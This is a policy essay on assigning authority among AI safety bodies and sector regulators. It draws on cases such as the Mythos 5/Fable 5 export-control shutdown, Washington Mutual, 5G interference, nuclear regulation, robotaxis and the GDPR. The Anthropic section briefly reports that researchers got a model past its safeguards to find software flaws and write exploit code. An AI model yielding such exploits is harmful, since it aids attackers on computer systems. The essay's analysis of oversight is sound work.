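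Two parliamentary committees have since called for a new body. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for one "with teeth" that would regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Covering the whole chain would close the gap between model and use. But the new body would overlap with nearly every existing regulator, since the medical assistant's supply chain ends in a hospital and the trading agents' supply chain ends on a stock exchange. It would need to take work from sector regulators or have a rule for sharing it.

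The other report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out in November and identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. The committee praised AISI but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, or action when officials and a company disagree about the model's safety. It recommended a statutory regulator, separate from AISI, with powers that include pausing a model's deployment.

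Its most useful suggestion for drawing the boundary is to divide the tasks. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This keeps a political judgement with people voters can remove. AISI could say how much the medical assistant would help someone modify a virus, but ministers would decide how much of that danger to accept in return for better care.

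The arrangement is vulnerable to delay because the regulator can enforce a limit only after ministers have set one. If they put off the decision, AISI could keep reporting dangers to a regulator with nothing to enforce. The committee lists the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds among the ten gaps. It also asks the government to explain how existing and new laws will work together. To do so, the government would have to specify where the new regulator's responsibility ends and that of the FCA or Ofcom begins.

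### Where the American safety body should sit

In the United States, the debate is as much about which part of government should house a safety body as about what the body should do. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan after AI companies complained about improvised government interventions. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and which polices them under the SEC's supervision.

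Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week. He proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, with a board of independent technical experts to review models. The reviews would require experts and computing power, which are expensive, and CAISI has little of either. Industry money would help pay for them, but it would also make the reviewers financially dependent on the companies they review. The government could reduce that dependence by fixing the fees in law and appointing the board itself.

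The SEC would be an odd parent agency for such a body. Its mission is to protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise capital. It could make good use of expertise on the trading agents, but its mission has nothing to do with dangerous biology. In twin peaks terms, the plan would put the body responsible for severe danger under a conduct regulator whose goals are easier to measure. It was also unclear in July what authority the SEC would have over AI companies that do not sell shares to the public. The White House accord of September did not set up a regulator of this kind.

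Congress has meanwhile discussed moving CAISI out of NIST. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, calls for a study of moving it to another Commerce Department office or making it a standalone agency within the department. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

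Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of Commerce because the department's main mission, economic growth, may conflict with safety. The objection to the Atomic Energy Commission applies here, because one secretary would otherwise oversee both promoting and restraining AI. The alternatives under discussion are the Departments of Energy, War and State. Energy has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, War knows military uses, and State knows diplomacy. But each has its own mission. War wants capable AI for its forces, and Energy inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's development work. A move would therefore change which goal competes with safety, and perhaps how often the two conflict.

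The White House has moved faster than Congress. In October, officials planned to transfer three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, but critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

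Both outcomes are possible at once. According to Transformer, CAISI's test results seem to have mattered less in the decisions on Anthropic's models earlier in the year than the opinions of people close to the president. Testers in the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made, but they would also work for the people whose preferences their findings might contradict. A statute could protect them better than a move to the White House by setting the centre's tasks, limiting the reasons for dismissing its director and requiring it to publish its assessments.

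## What happens when no rule says which regulator prevails

Two bodies that oversee the same AI system can disagree in four ways. A rule that settles one kind of disagreement may not settle the others, so a drafter should test a clause against all four.

### Four kinds of disagreement

In the banks' dispute, the safety body wants to stop a system that the sector regulator wants to allow. The law has to specify both whether the safety body's objection is binding and whether the system stays on sale until the dispute is resolved.

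The medical regulator may instead be the one that wants to withdraw the medical assistant, because it gets drug doses wrong, while the safety body has found no severe danger in it. Both findings can be correct, since a model that cannot help anyone modify a virus may still be bad at doses. A statute can settle most of these cases by stating that passing the safety body's tests does not entitle anyone to sell a product. The case is harder if the safety body wants the system to keep running, for instance because hospitals use it to detect outbreaks. The legislature must then decide whether to give the safety body a veto over enforcement.

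Sometimes two regulators give a firm conflicting orders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to research and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If a safety body made this compulsory and a data protection regulator ordered deletion after a week, the developer would have to break one of the orders. Instead of letting one body prevail outright, the law could require them to agree on a single order and specify which one the developer follows until they do.

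The last kind is hard to notice because nobody is arguing. After a crash involving the trading agents, the central bank might blame the model and leave the matter to the safety body, while the safety body might blame the market and leave it to the central bank. A duty to act would work better than a veto, which is useless when neither body has made a decision to block. Under this duty, whichever body hears of the danger first stays responsible until the other accepts the case in writing.

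### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners defending computer systems. The president had ordered a voluntary testing framework a week earlier, but agencies had not yet built it.

#### What is on the record

According to Anthropic's statement, the company, the US government, AISI and private groups tested the model for thousands of hours before its release. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers found something narrower: they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

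On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

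Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and one covering goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The law firm doubts that they support the order. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

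Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product. In its own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

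On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether he had followed the interagency process that the export control statute requires, and who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

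OpenAI had a new model ready at the same time. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limit. It agreed to this as a short-term step, but argued that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from the public and from cyber defenders. OpenAI described a request rather than an order, but it might not have seen much difference, since the government had just forced a competitor's product offline.

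#### What rests on unnamed sources

Much of what is known about who made the decision comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had an interest in how the story was told. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and officials had not objected. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a person close to the company went further and claimed that the government had approved the release. No statute gave any effect to officials' silence or approval, so Anthropic could not rely on either three days later.

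Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Bessent does not oversee AI testing. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

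The two sides describe 12 June differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat. A senior White House official called the controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a similar account, given on the record by David Sacks, an adviser to the president, who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. Lutnick signed the letter, but a US official told Axios that he was acting at President Trump's direction.

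CAISI's role is the hardest to establish. Transformer found that CAISI had little influence, but reports that it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. The official who spoke to Axios described a larger role, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first repairs as inadequate. Both accounts can be true if CAISI judged the repairs after others had decided on the shutdown. But the official's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing the assessments that might show which is right.

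Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Officials also disagreed about whose job this was. Sources told Axios that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). When no rule assigns responsibility, several bodies may try to handle the same matter, as happened here, or each may leave it to the other.

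The request to limit GPT-5.6's release followed concerns from Cairncross's office and the White House science office, according to a report relayed by TechSpot (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. The model was still on hold in early July. Later that month, Eastland and Cook reported that OpenAI had released it after making significant changes at the government's request. They also reported that both companies considered the government's demands excessive for the problems it had found.

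#### What the delay cost

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's warning, and officials lifted the controls 18 days later. Nobody had defined in advance what Anthropic had to fix or whom it had to satisfy, so the company negotiated with several agencies at once. The partners using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for at least two weeks, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. Slaughter and May note that organisations outside the United States still faced restrictions on using Mythos after 30 June.

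Anthropic's repair was a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It is unknown whether the shutdown prevented any attacks. If the officials were right about the danger, the shutdown ended a false approval after three days, but if Anthropic was right, it was a false refusal that affected every customer.

### Washington Mutual

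Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Two federal agencies had been watching the bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was its main supervisor and examined its safety. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its customers' deposits, so it would have to pay if the bank failed and its assets could not cover them. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC later used internal emails and interviews to reconstruct the two agencies' dispute in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010).

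OTS and the FDIC scored Washington Mutual on different scales. OTS used the scale common to bank supervisors, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest), and rated the bank 2 until February 2008, when it lowered the rating to 3. The FDIC also kept its own scale of risk to the insurance fund, from A to E (worst). It moved the bank from B to between B and C in 2004, to C in mid-2007, to D in early 2008 and to E that spring.

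The FDIC's growing concern about Washington Mutual hardly affected what it charged the bank. FDIC rules tied premiums to the OTS rating and the bank's capital, so Washington Mutual paid nothing from 2003 to 2006. The FDIC assessed $216 million for 2007 and the first half of 2008, but the bank paid only $51 million because Congress had granted banks a credit for earlier contributions.

The FDIC also needed permission from OTS to send in extra examiners. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk or was deteriorating. The inspectors general called this circular because the FDIC needed the access to judge the risk. OTS refused a request on 1 September 2006 and relented on 10 November. In 2007 OTS let examiners in but kept them from seeing the home loan files, even though careless lending was the FDIC's main worry.

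The open dispute over the rating began in 2008:

- **8 May:** An email gave the first sign that the FDIC disagreed with OTS's plan to keep the rating at 3. The FDIC thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital.
- **11 August:** FDIC regional officials sent OTS a written case for a 4.
- **28 August:** Regional officials met and still disagreed.
- **8 September:** The FDIC's head of supervision took the matter to OTS's chief operating officer, who replied that the regional stage of the protocol should finish first.
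- **10 September:** The FDIC told the bank's new chief executive that it intended to rate the bank a 4.
- **16 September:** Both agencies argued their cases before the FDIC's board.
- **18 September:** OTS agreed to a 4.
- **25 September:** OTS closed the bank, and the FDIC arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase.

A protocol for such disputes specified whom officials should approach next and allowed the FDIC to decide on its own rating if talks failed, but it did not require OTS to adopt that rating. OTS could postpone the later stage of the process on the grounds that the early stage was unfinished.

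The FDIC could also recommend enforcement action to OTS in writing, wait 60 days, and then ask its own board to act, though the director of OTS sat on that board. In an emergency the board could skip the wait. FDIC officials told the inspectors general that persuasion seemed easier than these steps. Persuasion took 133 days from the first email. A written recommendation on 8 May would have started a waiting period that ended on 7 July, although the board might still have refused to act.

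In practice OTS decided, because the official rating stayed the same until OTS changed its mind. By then it was too late for the lower rating to affect the bank's premiums or for regulators to make the bank raise capital. The insurance fund lost nothing because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank for $1.89 billion (Treasury OIG, 2010), though the bank's shareholders lost money.

The inspectors general attributed the failure mainly to management's risky lending, and many of the bad loans were already on the books by May 2008, so the dispute does not explain the failure. The FDIC had accepted every OTS rating before 2008 because borrowers were still paying and the bank was profitable. A rule letting the FDIC prevail would therefore have made no difference before then.

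### 5G near airports

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allocates radio frequencies to phone companies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Their dispute was about radio altimeters, which use radio waves to measure an aircraft's height above the ground. Altimeters operate between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, and the FCC wanted to sell frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz for 5G phone networks. Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown* explains that the gap between the two bands might not be enough because older altimeters, designed when the neighbouring frequencies were quiet, can pick up signals from well outside their own band.

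The FCC asked for public comments in 2018, and the FAA sent none. In early 2020 the FCC approved the plan with an empty buffer between the two uses. *Biden's FAA must learn to work with others*, an opinion piece in The Hill that blames the FAA, says the buffer was more than twice as wide as Boeing had suggested. It adds that the FAA apparently also did not raise the problem in the interagency committee that reviews such plans. In February 2021 the FCC auctioned the frequencies for about $81 billion.

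In June 2021, before the dispute became a crisis, Congress's audit office, the GAO, publicly pointed out in *Spectrum Management* that the agencies had no clear process for resolving matters on which they could not agree. In November, close to the planned 5G launch, the FAA warned that 5G might interfere with altimeters. American Action Forum's *Interagency Challenges to Allocating 5G Spectrum* contrasts this warning with the FCC's conclusion that the hazard was not a concern, and with similar networks abroad that had operated without harmful interference.

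The FCC had the legal power to license the networks and had already done so. The FAA could not cancel the licences, but it could restrict flights, and no phone company wanted to cause aircraft to be grounded. The FAA and the phone companies settled the dispute through a deal, without a joint decision by the two regulators. According to *2 key federal telecom agencies promise to play nice with wireless spectrum*, AT&T and Verizon switched on the service in January 2022, months late, and accepted limits near 50 airports until July 2023 so that airlines could upgrade their altimeters.

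Part of the trouble was missing data. FAA head Steve Dickson told Congress that the phone companies had not understood what information his agency needed because they had never had to give it to the government before (Next TV, *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues*). By then the FAA had cleared 90% of altimeters. If engineers had done this work before the auction, the agencies might have had only the remaining 10% to argue about, mostly on smaller, older aircraft.

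In August 2022 the FCC signed a new coordination agreement with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which represents federal users of the airwaves. The agreement could help the FCC hear the FAA's concerns sooner, but only if the FAA raises them.

### What the three cases support

| Case | Procedure that existed | What it lacked | From open dispute to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
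| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Voluntary testing, with a framework still to come | Criteria for stopping a model and for restoring it | 18 days |
| Washington Mutual | A protocol for referring disputes to more senior officials | A deadline, and someone to choose between the two ratings | 133 days |
| 5G near airports | Public comments and an interagency committee | A way to decide if the agencies still disagreed | About two months, with limits near airports until July 2023 |

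Without a rule, the outcome depended on which regulator had more leverage, and leverage had little to do with knowledge. OTS could wait because the existing rating stood until OTS acted. The FAA could disrupt air travel. In the AI case, Commerce could issue a binding order, but CAISI, which had tested the model, could not.

The cases support naming in advance who makes the final decision and by when. A procedure for discussion is not enough, since Washington Mutual's supervisors had one and were still following it two weeks before the bank closed. The Anthropic case suggests that a rule should cover restoring a system as well as stopping it. Officials there stopped the model quickly without any rule, which is the best argument for leaving them some freedom, because no legislature can list every danger beforehand. But an emergency power can coexist with published conditions for ending the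 emergency.

None of this shows that the safety body should prevail. If CAISI had controlled the decision and held the view Anthropic attributes to it, Fable might have stayed online. If the unnamed official's account is right, CAISI would have kept it offline until Anthropic improved the repairs. A deciding vote is also of little use to a regulator that lacks the facts, as the FDIC did when OTS withheld the loan files. ITIF's *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023) likewise argues that final decisions on radio frequencies need clear testing and data. A right to information before anyone has proved a danger may matter as much as the rule on which regulator prevails.

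Three disputes that went badly cannot show how often agencies without a rule reach a sensible answer. Successes are hard to find because no inspector general investigates and no committee holds a hearing when officials settle a disagreement over the phone. All three cases are also American, and in the AI and aviation disputes it is still unclear which side judged the danger correctly, so a firm rule might have produced the wrong answer sooner. A fairer test would collect every disagreement between the FDIC and banks' main supervisors over several years, including those settled quietly, and compare how long each took and what happened to the bank.

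## Ways to settle a disagreement without giving one regulator a veto

The agencies overseeing Washington Mutual had a procedure for discussing their disagreement but none for resolving it. A legislature can provide one in four ways: name a body to decide, require every regulator's consent, let the regulators vote, or refer the dispute to a higher authority. The choice determines who decides and what happens to the AI system in the meantime, and anyone who prefers that interim outcome has a reason to prolong the dispute.

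### Naming a body to decide

Britain plans to create such a body for nuclear power. In 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. Fingleton (2025) reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that a project needs approvals from several bodies, that any one of them can halt it, and that nobody has clear authority to end a deadlock. A defence project can face six regulators.

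One of his cases is the removal of asbestos from an old reactor at Winfrith. After four years of progress, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of the approved work plan. The site's operator had to get its own asbestos licence even though its contractor already had one. The delay lasted 12 months and cost about £8.5 million, and the work did not change.

Fingleton's evidence is limited because the taskforce's brief was to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety, and because the review does not cite the consultation responses behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check the regulators' side. A rule on disputes also would not fix every problem he describes. For example, one company told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the change,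 but the regulator said nobody had asked.

He proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members. The head of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the main safety regulator, would preside, and the prime minister would appoint independent members. The Commission would share the existing regulators' legal powers but use them only on substantial matters. If the safety and environmental regulators deadlocked, it could hold a public hearing, call in experts and make the final decision. ONR would still handle routine enforcement at existing plants.

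A developer could also ask the Commission to direct a regulator on how to handle an application in progress. Anthropic had no comparable body to ask in June 2026, when it was negotiating with several agencies at once.

Fingleton wants clear time limits but leaves the Commission to set them, and he proposes no default outcome for a missed deadline. A new reactor cannot go ahead without its approvals, so a missed deadline would presumably delay it. But an AI model may already be on sale when the dispute begins, and it would then stay on sale if the deadline were missed. A statute for AI would have to specify the default.

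Two parts of the design would need changing for AI. First, the Commission's president also runs one of the regulators whose disputes it would settle. Fingleton would have a deputy preside when there is a conflict of interest, but if the head of a safety body chaired an AI commission and the deputy came from the same body, the FCA would have reason to doubt that it could ever win. Second, Fingleton wants ONR and the Environment Agency to appoint internal challengers to question overly conservative decisions, but he proposes none to question overly permissive ones. That may suit an industry with an excellent safety record and very slow construction, but frontier models have no such record and are not slow to build, so an AI commission would need people looking for both kinds of mistake.

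#### What the government has done

The UK government's official response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), commits ministers to legislate for the Commission and have it fully working by summer 2028. Fingleton had asked for the end of 2027. He also proposed that the Commission have final sign-off on all substantial decisions, while ministers describe its job as resolving issues that regulators cannot agree on. The narrower role looks better for AI because it adds a step only when there is a dispute.

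Until the law passes, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) coordinates the other regulators. Its *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) calls it the default "lead regulator" for large projects. According to 39 Essex Chambers (2026), its partners are the defence nuclear regulator, the Planning Inspectorate and the environmental regulators of England, Scotland and Wales. ONR acts as a single point of contact, but no new law lets it overrule the other five, so it is not a lead regulator in the sense used here.

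By September 2026 the group had agreed its terms of reference and chosen priority projects, according to ONR's article *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) in Innovation News Network. Legislation is moving more slowly. The King's Speech in May included a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but Bevan Brittan's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no timetable for introducing it, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* lists the Commission only among the reforms the bill might contain. In June the energy minister, Shanks, told Parliament that work on the bill was under way (*Nuclear Power*, 2026). At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations.

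The Commission therefore has no record yet. Its closest precedent is a group of six organisations that has met quarterly since 2014 about Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria. Fingleton credits the group with removing barriers to urgent clean-up work, such as exporting old fuel from a storage pond, but adds that it has worked only where everyone agreed on an urgent priority. The regulators in the banks' dispute have no such agreement. Fingleton also cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and foreign nuclear commissions as successful models, but judging between other regulators is not the main job of either. The committee sets interest rates, and the commissions mostly regulate nuclear power themselves.

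### Requiring every regulator's consent

A company that wants to charge for driverless taxi rides in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The company gets the DMV's permit first and then applies to the CPUC. Either agency can later suspend its own permit. The default is therefore no service until both agencies approve, and continued service after launch unless one of them acts.

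Under joint consent, a company needs approval from more than one regulator. In 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Tesla to carry passengers in cars with human drivers, but Tesla could not use that permission to run a robotaxi service without the Department of Motor Vehicles' permits for driverless cars.

The best-known test of the system began in December 2022, when Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected that driverless cars had got in the way of fire engines. The city controlled neither permit, so it could give evidence but not block the plan. The CPUC postponed its vote twice. On 10 August 2023 it approved the request, and a similar one from Waymo, by three votes to one.

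A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 75 days after the CPUC's vote. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC then suspended the permission it had given Cruise. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

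Joint consent worked well for stopping Cruise's cars, because the agency that understood vehicle safety acted on its own authority, without first persuading the agency that had just approved the expansion. It worked less well beforehand, since both agencies had let Cruise onto the streets.

Both agencies also depended on Cruise for information. The DMV said Cruise left out the dragging when it first presented the crash video, but Cruise disputed this. The CPUC waited about two weeks for the full account, and Cruise later paid it $112,500 to settle the matter. A second consent adds less protection if both regulators rely on the same incomplete evidence. An AI statute could require developers to send any serious incident report simultaneously to every regulator whose consent is needed.

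San Francisco's complaint about fire engines did not fall clearly under either agency's job, because it concerned traffic around the cars more than the cars' own crashes or the treatment of passengers. A later state law, Assembly Bill 1777, addresses part of this problem by letting police, since July 2026, issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV.

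The system's decision times vary. Cruise waited about eight months for its vote. When Waymo asked to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco in early 2024, the CPUC's staff put the application on hold for up to 120 days after local objections, then approved it within two weeks. Waiting probably annoyed Waymo's customers, but it could be worse for banks trying to repair flaws before criminals find them.

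A legislature could set a deadline to prevent that, but if silence then counted as consent, a regulator would still have a veto until the deadline passed.

### Letting the regulators vote

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, lets national regulators outvote one another. A company that operates across the EU usually answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. When that authority proposes a decision, the other authorities concerned may object. The dispute then goes through these steps:

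1. The lead authority circulates a draft, and the others have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
2. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, it sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit.
3. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and may take another month if the case is complex.
4. If it still has no two-thirds majority, it gets two more weeks, and a simple majority is enough. The chair breaks a tie.
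5. The lead authority then has up to a month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

Under *Art. 65 GDPR Dispute resolution by the Board* (GDPR.eu), the Board's decision is binding on every point in the objection, including whether the company broke the law. The authorities may not issue their own decision while the Board is considering the matter.

The falling majority ensures that the Board can always reach a decision, but it also affects how members bargain. Suppose 60% of them want to ban a practice. They can't pass the ban in the first two months, when it needs two-thirds of the vote, but they can in the final two weeks. They therefore have little reason to compromise early unless they want a quick decision or broader support. Opponents know this, so they may settle for a modified ban while they can still block the original.

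#### The record

The Board adopted nine binding decisions of this kind between November 2020 and August 2023. The Irish regulator was the lead authority in eight of them, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The other, in June 2022, concerned a French draft decision about the hotel group Accor.

The votes made a large difference to the fines. In the WhatsApp case of July 2021, the Irish regulator had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but it imposed €225 million after the Board's decision. In a 2023 case about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States, the Irish draft included no fine, but the final decision included one of €1.2 billion.

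The Board took 55 days to decide the WhatsApp case after the Irish regulator referred it, and 84 days to decide the case about data transfers. The second figure is longer than the legal maximum because the time limit starts only after the Board's staff have checked that the file is complete. Both decisions took less time than the Washington Mutual dispute, in which the supervisors argued for 133 days.

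The delay before a vote is a bigger problem. Privacy campaigners filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The EDPB lists its binding decisions on those complaints under 5 December 2022, more than four and a half years later. The deadlines in Article 65 apply only after the lead authority has written a draft decision and another authority has objected, so a slow lead authority can delay the whole process, much as OTS delayed the later stage of its dispute with the FDIC. The EU has since adopted a regulation that will normally give lead authorities 15 months to write a draft, but it does not apply until 2027.

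The company usually carries on as before while the regulators settle their dispute. That works better for a dispute about past advertising practices than for one about a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The GDPR has a faster procedure for emergencies, in which a national authority can impose a temporary measure in its own country and ask the Board for an urgent decision. Norway's regulator did this in July 2023, when it banned some of Meta's targeted advertising in Norway for three months. In October the Board ordered a ban across the European Economic Area.

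Companies and regulators can contest what the Board does. Guidelines from the EDPB (2021) describe a company's right to be heard and to see the file, the Board's duty to give reasons, and the remedies available in court. The Irish regulator sued after the Board accepted many of the objections to its drafts on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and told it to carry out new investigations. The regulator argued that the Board had no power to order them, but the General Court rejected that challenge in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025).

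#### Who gets a seat

The EDPB's members do the same job in different countries. They disagree about how to apply one law, and each new member adds another specialist in that law. A board of AI regulators would bring together bodies with different jobs, so which bodies were members could determine how its votes turned out.

Suppose Britain created a board with one seat for AISI and one for each of the 19 regulators that the science department asked for AI plans. AISI could be right about a dangerous capability and lose by 19 votes to 1, even though most of the other regulators would know little about the capability, since they regulate other things. Giving AISI several votes would help, but could give it enough to veto decisions on its own.

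A vote between only two regulators ties whenever they disagree, so whoever breaks the tie makes every contested decision. A legislature that appoints a tie-breaker is therefore choosing the final decision-maker, and it might as well state that in the statute.

### Referring the dispute upwards

#### The European Commission

The EU AI Act sends some disputes between national authorities to the European Commission. Suppose a French authority finds that an AI system for screening job applicants breaks the Act and puts people at risk. The authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally ban the system in France and must notify the Commission and the other member states.

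Under the text adopted in 2024, the Commission and the other member states then have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the system too. If another national authority objects, or if the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, the Commission consults the French authority and the company, and must decide within six months of the original notification. If it supports the ban, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, France must lift the ban.

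The two periods are 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits, such as some forms of manipulation. A neighbouring article covers systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk. Drafters copying any of these periods should take them from the current consolidated text.

This procedure handles delay in almost the opposite way to the GDPR's. The ban stays in force in France during the dispute, and if no one else objects, it extends across the EU. An authority that sees a danger can therefore act before the disagreement is settled. If it is wrong, French users may lose a safe system for six months, although users elsewhere can keep it until the Commission decides.

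Older EU product laws contain similar procedures. In April 2013 the Commission upheld a Danish ban on a type of earthmoving machine that lacked protection against falling objects, and in 2015 the EU's General Court rejected the manufacturer's challenge. The case shows that the Commission can settle such a dispute and defend its decision in court, but it is weaker evidence of how well the Commission would judge an AI system. An inspector can see whether a machine has a protective structure, while two teams of experts may test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

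The Commission also has a stake in some of these disputes because its AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If France banned a product because of a flaw in the underlying model, the Commission might have to judge a case that reflected badly on its own supervision. A drafter could reduce this conflict of interest by having an independent panel assess the technical evidence first.

#### Elected leaders

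A government can also let senior ministers decide. The British example is Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee. Because it covers both AI's opportunities and its safety, the same ministers would consider both sides of a dispute like the banks'. The committee is too new to have a record, and the announcement from 10 Downing Street named no members apart from Burnham and set no steps, deadline or default outcome for disputes between regulators.

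British Cabinet committees normally reach a collective position that binds ministers, while the legal powers stay with individual ministers and regulators. The committee could agree that the government wants the banks to have the model, or wants AISI's warning to prevail, but it could not order the FCA to act. A minister or regulator with a suitable statutory power would have to carry out the decision. Existing law would apply while the committee deliberated, so a model already on sale would stay on sale.

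The reason to involve elected leaders is that how much danger the public should accept in exchange for better protected savings is a political judgement, which no estimate from AISI or the FCA can settle. The parliamentary committee's division of tasks has the same basis.

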